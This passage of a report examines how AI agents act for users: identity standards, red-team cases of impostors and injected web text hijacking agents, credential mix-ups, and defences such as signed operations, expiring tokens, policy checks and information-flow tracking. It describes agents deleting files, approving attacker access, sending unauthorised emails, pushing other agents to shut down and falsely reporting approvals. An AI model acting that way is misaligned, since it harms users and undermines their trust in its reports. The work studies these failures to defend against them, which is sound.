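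A self-modifying agent may also keep the same name while it changes. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email or payments. They recommend a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, and they list a changed prompt or a poisoned memory among the reasons to withdraw its access. An assistant that updates its memory every day can't wait for approval each time, but requiring approval for new tools and wider permissions is more practical because those changes are rarer. The record of what the operator approved also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

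Ordinary consumers may wait longest for agents with their own identities. NIST notes that a business has little control over the agents its customers bring, and may not be able to tell a customer from an agent using her login. The industry is at an early stage of developing credentials that link a consumer's agent to her identity.

### Official guidance and standards

NIST has not yet issued detailed technical guidance on agent identity. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began addressing the subject in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November 2026.

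NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". The centre has released a summary of the comments and accepts more on a rolling basis. It is using them to decide whether to build a demonstration or produce something else, and has yet to release a draft project description.

The IETF has standards for parts of the problem, but no agreed way to combine them for agents. McGuinness (2026) observes that the existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent who acts for whom across different kinds of token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* proposes one, but this draft is an individual's proposal and expires on 1 November 2026. The table gives the status of the main documents, mostly as Surapani and colleagues recorded it on 16 August 2026.

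| Document | Status | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | Published IETF standard | Tokens that name both the user and the agent |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Published IETF standard | Structured limits, such as an amount |
| OAuth 2.1 | IETF working-group draft | Tighter security rules for OAuth as a whole |
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Individual draft that no working group has adopted | Agents as programs with delegated authority, and user context kept for audit |
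| OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation | Individual draft | A common format for recording who acts for whom |
| MCP authorization | Project specification, revised 28 July 2026 | Tokens limited to one server, and requests for more access when needed |

The MCP revision is the most directly useful to an agent's developer today. It lets an agent start with a narrow scope and request a wider one only when a server rejects a call for lack of permission, so the agent holds less access that it doesn't use. But the specification covers only the connection between one client and one server. It has no field for the user's task, so a hijacked agent can request more access for a purpose the user never had, and whoever approves the request has to notice that it doesn't fit the task.

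## How can an agent be led to act as its user against the user's wishes?

An agent can act as someone against that person's wishes in three ways, each of which calls for a different check. An impostor may give it orders, outside text may steer it while it works for the right user, or it may use another person's login by mistake.

| Failure | Who chooses the harmful action | What a check must compare |
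|---|---|---|
| An impostor gives the agent orders | The impostor | The sender's identity with the owner's |
| Outside text steers the agent | The author of the text | The action with the user's task |
| The agent uses the wrong account | Nobody | The owner of the login with the person who asked |

### An impostor gives the orders

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, set up six OpenClaw agents and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had an email account, memory files and access to Discord, a group-chat service. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had unrestricted shell access and could edit every file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

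A researcher changed their display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In a channel where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests, it detected that the account's permanent ID was unchanged and refused again. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier exchange in this channel and accepted the name without checking the ID. On the researcher's orders, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access to the agent.

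Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. That would help only on Discord, and the check would still depend on the model and on a file the agent can edit. It would be more reliable for the harness to look up the sender's ID and reserve the most dangerous tools for the owner. A list of people allowed to message the agent would not be enough, because these agents were meant to talk to people other than their owners.

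The agents resisted some impostors, though not always for good reasons. A researcher emailed two of them, claiming to be their owner and saying that a thief had taken over his email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly disbelieved him, but they confirmed their view by messaging the supposedly stolen Discord account. A real thief would have given the same reassuring answer, so the agents could not have told a false alarm from a real one this way.

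Outsiders could often get an agent to comply without posing as its owner. The agent Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email that contained it.

In a case that Shapira and colleagues call "agent corruption", an outsider gained lasting influence over Ash. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for running the chat server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, which was on an outside website. After the researcher changed it, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and sent emails without permission. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

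A check on what the agent saves to memory would probably have missed this attack, because the saved link looked harmless and stayed the same when the rules in the linked document changed. If the harness had stored a fixed copy of the document, the researcher would have had to get Ash to save each new version, and a check could have examined it.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which they exposed a weakness and five in which the agents mostly resisted, but they did not record every failed attempt. Several researchers had tried to pose as Ash's owner before one succeeded. The agents also ran an early version of OpenClaw with much broader permissions than a cautious user would allow.

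### Outside text steers a signed-in agent

Checking the sender's identity doesn't help when the agent is working for the right user but follows instructions in text that someone else wrote. The attacker can then use the agent to get past a step that a service reserves for the account holder.

Consent phishing is an older fraud that targets people. The attacker registers an application with a service and lures a signed-in user to the service's real consent screen. If she approves, the application gets access to her account. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested whether a browser agent would click the approval button for her.

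In his first scenario, the user asked the agent to summarize a page about setting up a billing export. The attacker could write text on that page but couldn't change the user's request, the agent's prompt or the browser. The attacker added a two-sentence note that presented an access review as an unfinished step in the work and linked to it. The agent followed the link to another site, approved an outside application's request for access to the user's workspace, and reported this to the user as progress.

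The second scenario involved a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends notices of events in an account. The user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks listed in a guide, and the attacker's note in the guide supplied the address for her billing events. She had delegated the setup work but had not chosen that address.

Hossen ran both scenarios in June 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs (53 access grants and 20 webhook registrations). They sent no such request in the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the attacker's, though the harmless version of the first scenario also left out the link to the access review.

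The agents made all 53 grants even though the consent screen displayed an access code containing the word "privileged". In ten of them, the screen also included a request to review the details before approving.

Ordinary web defences don't help much either. Browsers stop a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but an agent can read an instruction on one site and carry it out on another. Services can check that a form came from their own page, but the agent passes this check because it opens the genuine page and submits the form there. Like Hardy's compiler, it uses one party's authority on a target chosen by another.

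### A written policy and a check at the service

For the consent scenario, Hossen then added a policy to Haiku's prompt that only the user's task, not text on a web page, could authorise access. The agent still completed the unauthorised grant in 7 of 10 runs and sent no request in the other three. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 35% to 93%.

The same policy looked much stronger on an earlier version of the test pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. Those pages marked the attacker's note as untrusted in their code, used web addresses that named each party's role, and called the consent screen by its usual technical name. Real attackers wouldn't label their text for the model, so the neutral pages are the better test. Because the two versions differed in several ways, Hossen can't say which difference mattered.

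| Defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Unauthorised grants on neutral pages | Unauthorised grants on labelled pages | Authorised grants completed on neutral pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Written policy | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Authority envelope gate | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The authority envelope gate applies the same policy in the service's code. An authority envelope is the exact set of access grants that a user's task authorises, fixed before the agent starts. Hossen represents a grant as a triple (*c*, *a*, *s*), where *c* is the application that wants access, *a* is the account and *s* is the scope of the access. If *V* is the envelope, the service completes a request only when

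(*c*, *a*, *s*) ∈ *V*

A request for a summary authorises no grants, so its envelope is empty and the service refuses any approval the agent submits. If the user names an application and an account, the envelope contains that grant. A webhook needs only an address, but the vague request to complete pending setup tasks doesn't include one, so its envelope is also empty.

With the gate on, the agents sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected it every time. Some agents retried after a refusal, which brought the total to 103 requests. In 73 other runs, the user's task named the grant or webhook, and the service admitted all of the requests.

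The gate's 70 rejections followed from its design, because an empty envelope can't match any request. They still show that the attacker's note misled the agents every time. The 73 authorised runs show that the gate doesn't refuse everything.

Hossen also used a near-miss control, in which the user's task and the page differed in one detail. The user authorised the application to access an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Haiku submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and submitted nothing.

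The control tests whether the envelope is precise enough. An envelope that named only the application would have allowed Haiku's mistake, because the application was the right one. The same problem could arise with scopes, because Hossen's gate takes the scope from the service's record of the pending request, not from the user's task. In practice, the application chooses what scope to request, so a real envelope would have to limit the scope too.

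### What the service must know

The gate works only if the service can identify when an agent is operating the session. Otherwise, it might treat the agent's click as the user's, or block the user when she approves something herself. The service also needs the task's envelope, which must arrive through a channel that no web page can influence.

Hossen's test server received both pieces of information directly. A company that runs agents on its own applications could arrange this too. An outside service would need a way to recognise agents and receive envelopes from their users. A delegation token could identify the agent, but an impersonation token would make the agent look like the user.

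Webhooks partly avoid this because a webhook request contains the full address, which a proxy or the agent's own browser could compare with the task before the request reaches the service. An approval click may not contain the application's name or the account, which the service keeps in its own record, so the service has to make that comparison.

A person or program also has to turn the user's words into an envelope. Hossen used a program that recognised the two forms of authorised task in his test and gave every other task an empty envelope. In some runs, he wrote the envelope by hand. A program that handled ordinary requests would make mistakes, which could block actions the user wanted or permit ones she didn't. The tests therefore show that the service can enforce a correct envelope, but not how often a program would produce one.

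The gate can also be inconvenient. A user who asks the agent to follow a setup guide must repeat the request with the webhook's address, even if the guide is genuine. Hossen's guides never contained a legitimate address that the gate would have refused, so he did not measure how often this would happen. The gate covers only the actions where a service installs it, so an attacker can steer the agent to any other part of the site that grants the same access without a check.

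Blocking the action didn't remove the attacker's influence on the conversation. In 49 of the 53 gated consent attacks, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the access review herself. In two others, it wrongly reported that access had been approved. A user who trusted the agent might click the approval button, and the service would accept the click as her own. The service should therefore notify the user directly when it refuses an action, and she should treat the agent's summary as possibly influenced by the page.

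The test covered few pages and models. In the main evaluation, each scenario used one attack note, and the agents read the pages as text, without images. The test server had no login and never asked the user to confirm her identity again, as some services do before allowing sensitive access. The attack was less reliable in other trials. On the labelled pages, OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 completed 4 of 10 attacks. With a less direct note in small print, Haiku completed 4 of 10 and GPT-5.4 completed none. The 73 of 73 result therefore applies to direct, visible notes on these pages and is not a general success rate for web attacks.

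### Why a low injection rate is not a boundary

Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions, and on some tests the attacks' success rates are low. Anthropic reported rates for Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for one attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses.

Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, which performed as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The card also acknowledges that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow at least some malicious instructions, so better results on injection tests don't mean better resistance to every kind of harmful request.

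An attacker who can keep trying benefits even from a very low success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one success is about 9.5%. That is more than the 5% to 6% Anthropic reported, so repeated attempts could explain the increase even if the attacker learned nothing between them. An attacker could also send one email to each of 10,000 assistants. At a success rate of 0.1%, about ten would follow the instructions.

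The attack success rate also varies greatly between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives results from Gray Swan's own comparison, which used 15 indirect prompt injection attacks. The rate ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Claude models came close to the best result, and open models were generally more vulnerable. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the same comparison. OpenClaw lets users choose the model, so two people with the same assistant could have very different levels of protection.

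A new attack can also succeed far more often than the attacks in a test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and all 720 attempts failed. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a new attack for Claude Code's auto mode. After an ordinary request to summarise a web page, the agent ended up running the attacker's code in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts, although Rehberger never told the model to do anything harmful.

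Hossen's gate, by contrast, returned the same result however persuasive the note was, because it compared the request with values that the note couldn't change. Engineers can still make mistakes when building such a gate, but an attacker can't get past a correct one by finding better wording.

A single successful injection can have lasting effects. An approved application may keep its access after the agent's session ends, and a webhook keeps sending data until someone removes it. A low injection success rate is still useful, especially against harms that a gate can't prevent, such as a misleading summary. But an assistant that can grant access to the user's accounts also needs a check that works when the model is wrong.

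### The agent uses the wrong person's account

An agent can also misuse a user's account without being attacked. Suppose an office assistant keeps one memory for everyone it serves. It saves Alice's airline login while helping her, then retrieves it when Bob asks to change his flight. If the assistant uses her login, it may change her booking instead of his.

So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied this problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. An agent can log in to these users' accounts and change them, so the researchers could see which account it used for every request. They measured three events separately:

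- **Exposure** means that another user's login reaches the agent's prompt.
- **Behaviour** means that the agent acts in that user's account.
- **Changed state** means that the account is different afterwards.

In AppWorld, an agent can get into another user's account only with a login from its prompt, and it can change the account only by acting in it. The probability of harm is therefore

*P*(*S*) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*B* | *E*) × *P*(*S* | *B*)

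where *E* is exposure, *B* is the agent's use of the wrong account and *S* is a change to it. In a system where users share files or send each other messages, one user's account can affect another's, so the formula would miss some harm.

With a shared memory of 763 past logins, the usual search retrieved another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. But the agents rarely used these logins, so a test that measured only how often they were retrieved would greatly overstate the danger. DeepSeek Flash acted in the wrong account in none of 60 runs when notes were written as past events, and in 3 of 60 when they were presented as facts about the current user.

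In a follow-up stress test, So and colleagues examined when exposure leads to misuse. They replaced the user's own login for one app in memory with another user's valid login, presented as a record from the user's own sessions without naming its owner. All seven models used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs, and changed the other user's account in up to 43%.

For example, all 35 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 exposed another user's login, so *P*(*E*) was 1. The agent used the login in 31 runs (89%), and the account changed in 15 of those 31 (48%). Multiplying the three rates gives 43%, the share of all runs in which another user's account changed.

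This understates the harm, because So and colleagues counted only lasting changes. In the email app, most misuse involved reading another person's mail, which left the account unchanged. In 29 runs, an agent used someone else's account and still passed AppWorld's official test of whether it had completed its task. In one, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card.

### Naming the owner of each login

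The agents acted in the wrong account much less often when the memory named the owner of each login. The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which each model acted in the wrong account. A record lists the username and password, while an episode describes an earlier session in one sentence.

| Model | Record, no owner | Record, owner at the end | Episode, no owner | Episode, owner named |
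|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

The main comparison is between the last two columns, where only the owners' names differ. Across 305 pairs of runs, including 60 from an earlier set of tasks, naming the owner cut the number of runs with misuse from 92 to 1. The starting rate was therefore about 30%, compared with 80% to 94% in the harsher record test. Three models had little room to improve because they almost never committed misuse even when the owner was unnamed.

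Adding names to records also reduced misuse, but their position seemed to matter. A label at the end of the line had little effect on Sonnet 5. With the owner's name at the beginning, Sonnet 5's misuse fell to 3 of 35 runs and DeepSeek's fell to 4. The wording changed along with the position, so the test can't separate their effects.

A general rule was less effective. When So and colleagues told the agents to use a stored login only if it belonged to the user who was asking, DeepSeek's misuse fell from 31 to 13 runs and Sonnet's only from 31 to 25. The agents needed to know who owned the login to apply that rule, but the records didn't show it. They also seldom checked. In an earlier set of tasks, Sonnet looked up whose account it had entered in only 5 of 116 runs after logging in with another user's details.

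Much of the misuse returned when So and colleagues labelled another user's login with the name of the person making the request. With episodes, DeepSeek used the wrong account in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19, about as often as each did without names. When the owner's name was at the start of a record, the figures rose to 32 and 30. The wrong name makes someone else's login look like the user's own, so the agent doesn't see the mismatch that a correct name would reveal. The service can't correct the mistake because the password is valid.

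The owner's name should therefore come from the authenticated session in which the agent saved the login, not from the model's guess or a claim made in conversation. Without this rule, Ash might have recorded the wrong name if it had saved a login after accepting the false owner. Even correct names don't establish whom the agent may act for. When So and colleagues added an unverified claim that directed the agent to another person's named account, DeepSeek acted in that account in 9 of 10 runs and Sonnet in 8 of 10.

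With a memory that held only the user's own logins, agents also completed three to five fewer tasks per model when the notes were episodes with named owners. Some of this drop may come from the episode format rather than the named owners, because agents trusted records more readily than episodes. So and colleagues call their main comparison exploratory, because they chose it after collecting most of the data. They also used one simulated environment and mostly wrote the memory notes from templates, so the results may not carry over to notes that agents write for themselves.

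Giving each user a separate memory would prevent the mix-up more reliably. So and colleagues tried 54 ways of storing and searching the shared memory, and another user's login reached the prompt for between 28.9% and 99.6% of the required apps, depending on the method. Only separating the memory by user removed the exposure. In the office, the agent would then search only Bob's notes when handling his request, and it would have to ask for his airline login if it had never saved one.

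## Which designs confine delegated authority to the task?

Four kinds of design are meant to limit an agent to what its current task needs. A credential broker keeps the user's keys and uses them only for operations the user has authorised. Expiring capability tokens give the agent access for one subtask and stop working when that subtask ends. A policy check compares each action with rules chosen for the task. Information-flow tracking records where each piece of data came from and restricts what the agent can do with it. All four can stop a hijacked agent from acting outside its task, but none can verify on its own that a payment the user asked for is going to the right account.

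Suppose a user asks her agent to pay the plumber's invoice in her email. The invoice is for $480, and the plumber's bank account ends in 4417. An attacker wants the money to go to an account ending in 9902. He might send a separate email telling the agent to pay 9902 (a planted instruction). Or he might break into the plumber's mailbox and send an invoice that lists 9902 as the account (a forged invoice).

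| Design | Does it stop the planted instruction? | Does it stop the forged invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | Yes, if the user compares the account on her screen with the invoice | Only if she knows the plumber's real account number |
| Expiring capability tokens | Only if the task's rules name the plumber's account | Only if the task's rules name the plumber's account |
| Policy check | Yes, if the policy names the right account or the approver refuses the wrong one | Only if the right account number came from somewhere else |
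| Information-flow tracking | Yes, if the agent's plan reads only the plumber's email | Only with a rule that also holds up genuine invoices |

These answers follow from the rules of each design, not from tests of this exact request.

### A signature for each use of a credential

An agent that holds a bank token can use it for as long as the token is valid, so one successful injection can lead to many payments. A proxy can keep the token secret by adding it after a request leaves the sandbox, but it still carries out whatever the agent requests. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, which also requires the user's signature on the operation.

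The protocol has four parties. The requester is the agent, and the authorizer is usually the user, who signs on her own device. The custodian is the broker, a program that stores her secrets in encrypted form. The environment is the service that accepts the secret, in this case the bank. A payment works like this:

1. Beforehand, the user registers a passkey with the custodian. A passkey is a credential that stays locked in her device and works only after she confirms, for example with a fingerprint. The custodian encrypts the bank token so that decrypting it requires a key derived from the passkey.
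2. The agent makes an ordinary payment request with a placeholder where the token would go. The broker turns the request into an exact description of the operation, such as $480 to the account ending in 4417, once, within five minutes. It adds a random number that works only once.
3. The user's device displays the description. If she approves, the passkey signs it and, in the same step, provides the key that unlocks the bank token.
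4. The custodian checks the signature, the expiry time and the random number. It then decrypts the token, makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

The passkey signs the value

*β* = *H*(*d* ∥ *r* ∥ *H*(*o*))

where *o* is the description of the operation, *r* is the random number, *d* is a fixed label for this use of the passkey, and ∥ joins the parts together. *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. If a hijacked agent changed 4417 to 9902 after the user signed, *H*(*o*) would change and the signature would no longer match. The agent couldn't reuse an old approval either, because the custodian accepts each *r* only once.

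Yu and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a hijacked agent gains no reusable secret and can cause only operations that the user authorised. The proof requires the description shown to the user to include every field that affects the operation. If the description omitted the field that makes a payment repeat every month, a hijacked agent could set that field without the user seeing it. The user's device must also display the description faithfully, and the custodian must be kept separate from any code that the model can influence. With OpenClaw's default settings, that requires protecting the custodian from the agent's shell.

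SUDP then depends on the user's judgement. She can catch the planted instruction by comparing the 9902 on her screen with the 4417 on the invoice, but she can't catch the forged invoice this way because the two numbers match. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SUDP carries out a dangerous operation if the device displayed it correctly and the user signed it.

SUDP's software adds little delay. A request took 1.21 milliseconds with it and 0.45 without, but the test simulated the passkey and left out the time a person needs to read and confirm. Yu and colleagues haven't tested how many approvals realistic work would require. That number matters more than the delay because users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

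The user can reduce the number of approvals by signing a standing grant, which covers repeated operations until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest this for low-risk jobs such as reading an inbox. A hijacked agent can do anything the grant covers without asking, so a grant for payments of up to $500 to anyone would let both attacks through. Signing each operation separately suits payments better than coding sessions, which involve many small actions.

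### Access that ends with the subtask

A coding agent may need access to a file for only a few minutes, but a sandbox usually grants it for the whole session. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this leftover access. In its main example, an agent adds a timeout option to one file and must make a matching change in a second. If the agent can still edit the second file after making that change, a malicious instruction it reads later can lead it to misuse that access.

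Santos-Grueiro's Portico is a monitor between the agent and its tools that enforces a task contract. The contract lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, which events end each grant and what is always forbidden. When the agent requests the second file, Portico checks the contract for a rule that allows it. If there is one, Portico gives the agent capability tokens for reading and writing that file. Once the tests pass, Portico removes the tokens from the agent's list of tools and refuses any later call that uses them. The file's name may still be in the model's context, but the agent can't access the file with the name alone.

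A grant can end or be renewed only through a trusted event, such as a test the monitor ran itself, a signal from the workflow software or a decision by a logged-in user. The model can't keep its access by generating a claim that the task still requires the file.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same tokens at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent tried to reread a file after its subtask had ended, Portico refused every time, while the other version always allowed it.

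In six further cases, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder 30B received a malicious instruction to reuse an old token. The attempts involved changing files, altering version-control data and sending data over the network. All six succeeded when the token didn't expire, and none succeeded with Portico. These results confirm that expiry works as designed, but don't show how often agents misuse old access in ordinary work.

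Expiry and narrow grants also prevent agents from completing some tasks. The next table covers five runs of each of 37 coding tasks, most of which needed temporary access to something beyond the initial files.

| Access given to the agent | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of allowed tools | 97% |
| Portico with initial access only | 21% |
| Portico with temporary grants | 87% |

Open-ended tasks are a serious problem for rules written in advance, as the 21% shows. Many need more than the obvious files, and an agent confined to those files has to stop. Temporary grants recovered most of the lost work, but whoever wrote the contract had to foresee them too. In further runs on real code projects, Portico completed 31 of 42, while the version without expiry completed all 42. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no way to regain it, and sometimes the model didn't request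 a new grant.

Portico's main tests recorded no forbidden actions, but they used the same contract to set the rules and to score the results, so they couldn't reveal a mistake in the contract. If a contract grants access to the wrong file, Portico allows that access. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

Portico has been built only for coding tools, but the same idea could apply to paying the invoice. A token that allowed only one payment of $480 to the account ending in 4417 would stop both attacks. If the token allowed one payment to any account, either attack could still succeed, but a second theft would be impossible after the bank confirmed the first payment.

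### A policy for each request

Writing a contract by hand is impractical for an assistant whose job changes with every message. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy instead. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive, such as a mail search limited to the plumber's address. Code between the agent and its tools blocks any call that no rule allows. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it reads any untrusted text.

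The agent may discover what it needs only as it works, so the model can propose a new policy after a tool returns a result. By then, it may have read a malicious email. Progent therefore sends each proposal to a solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

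Automatic updates can only narrow the agent's authority. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval. The user can review expansions herself or choose a setting that always accepts or always denies them.

Suppose the first policy for the invoice allows only a search of the user's mail. After the agent reads the invoice, the model proposes an expansion of the policy to allow a payment to the account listed on the invoice. Under "always deny", the plumber doesn't get paid, and under "always accept", the money goes to that account even if it is the wrong one. If a person reviews the expansion instead, they have to notice when the account number is wrong.

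The first policy might instead allow payment to any account, because the user asked for a payment. After reading the invoice, the model proposes to limit payments to the account it names. Because this change narrows the policy, it takes effect without approval. The new limit protects the user from planted instructions that the agent reads later if the invoice is genuine, but directs the payment to 9902 if it is forged. The solver can prove that the agent's authority hasn't grown, but it can't determine which account is right.

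Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data. For agents running on GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The researchers set Progent to accept every expansion, as a careless user might, so the solver blocked nothing and the 1.0% mainly reflects how well the model wrote policies. The first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and human review of every expansion reduced it to zero.

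Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, probably in part because the researchers had allowed harmless read-only tools from the start. Progent also lowered the attack success rate by fewer percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, from 6.8% to 0.5%, than with GPT-4o, which is an older model.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such policies, and that automatic updates rely on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver removes that reliance only if whoever approves expansions refuses the bad ones. Progent also can't stop attacks that stay within the task, such as text that persuades an agent to buy the attacker's product over other suitable ones. If a user adds Progent as a proxy without changing the agent's code, it doesn't check the agent's built-in tools, which often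 include the shell.

### Policies for a browser

Rules about tool calls work poorly in a browser, where the tool may be a click at a screen position, and the same click could open an email or delete one. Even a ban on visiting a site is easy to get around. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that couldn't open a site directly reached it through a search engine. Their browser extension, also called ceLLMate, checks the web requests that clicks produce.

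In ceLLMate, the website's developers or another trusted party write the policies in advance. A file on the site lists the requests that matter for security and what each one does, such as placing an order. A second list contains ready-made policies, such as a maximum purchase price. A language model that sees only the user's request and the list of policies selects the ones that fit and fills in the values. The user confirms the selection, which then stays fixed while the agent works. ceLLMate can also count requests, so an agent with a $50 limit can't get around it by placing two $49 orders.

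Choosing a policy from a list is easier than writing one. On 209 tasks, three models chose the right set of policies 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of site. One mistake gave the agent permission to add goods to a shopping cart when the user had asked for a wishlist. Another left out permission to rename a list that the user wanted renamed. The models had more trouble with values, and on 32 shopping tasks they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time.

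If a user's instruction is too vague, ceLLMate grants no access. It would refuse "pay the plumber's invoice" until the user named the websites of her mail provider and bank. But if a website's list of requests is incomplete or wrong, the agent can end up with the same access it would have without ceLLMate.

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate, a browser extension, with twelve scripts that imitated a hijacked agent on GitLab, a code-hosting site. The scripts tried to steal access tokens, delete projects and add an attacker as a collaborator. ceLLMate blocked them all, but each attack needed an action that the policy forbade. If the policy allows comments, ceLLMate doesn't check what the agent writes in them, so a comment could still contain private data. The extension made pages take 7% to 15% longer to load, but the researchers did not measure how it affected task completion across a wide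 range of sites.

In the invoice example, a bank policy that limited only the amount would allow both attacks. A policy that also specified the account would stop them, but the user would have to enter the account number herself, because ceLLMate doesn't read her email when it selects policies. Hossen's envelope gate requires the same of a user who follows a setup guide. ceLLMate also assumes that the agent can't change browser settings or read local files, which may not be true of an assistant with a shell on the same computer.

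### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two language models. One sees the user's request but not her email, and writes a short program to carry out the request. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email   = find_email(from="plumber", subject="invoice")
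account = extract(email, "account number")
amount  = extract(email, "amount due")
pay(account, amount)
```

The other model reads the email and extracts the account number and the amount, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. The record for `account` shows that it came from the email, and the interpreter can check that record against a policy before the program calls `pay`.

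A planted instruction in another email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the instruction. But the forged invoice changes only the value of `account`, so the program runs as written and pays account 9902. A policy could block any account number that comes from an email, but it would also block the plumber's genuine invoice. It could instead require the user to confirm the number, but then she would have to recognise the wrong account, as with SUDP.

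Restricting what the second model may return doesn't solve this either. *SPIDES* (2026) tests defences for browser agents, including one whose isolated model can return a number or a choice from a fixed list, but no free text. This blocks instructions, but the model can still return false data, such as a wrong account number.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which attaches two labels to data. The integrity label records whether the source is trusted, and the confidentiality label records who may see the data. A value made from several others gets the lowest integrity and the strictest confidentiality among them. If the agent combines a private email with text from a web page, the result is private and untrusted. A rule can then stop the agent from sending it to a stranger, a restriction that OAuth scopes can't express.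 However, someone has to label the data sources in advance, as Shi and colleagues point out.

Open-ended tasks weaken the separation between plan and data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes new tests of CaMeL in which one task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model didn't have the steps in advance, so it wrote a program that carried out whatever steps the file contained, with an instruction for each available tool. With policy checks off, text in the file could determine the agent's actions, and two attacks succeeded this way.

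The original CaMeL evaluation had also recorded two successful injections. In one, a document directed a payment, much like the forged invoice. CaMeL's developers consider this kind of attack outside its scope. In the other, the benchmark wrongly counted an exact quotation from hotel reviews as an attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that the same kinds of cases remained in four independently built systems, and argues that they mark a limit of information-flow defences in general.

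### How much work does information-flow tracking block?

The 2025 tests showed that information-flow designs could stop most injections on a benchmark. Later work has looked more closely at how these designs affect task completion. In the new tests of CaMeL, turning on the policy checks blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Some attacks succeeded with the checks off. In the same comparison, a system called Randori had near-perfect security and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

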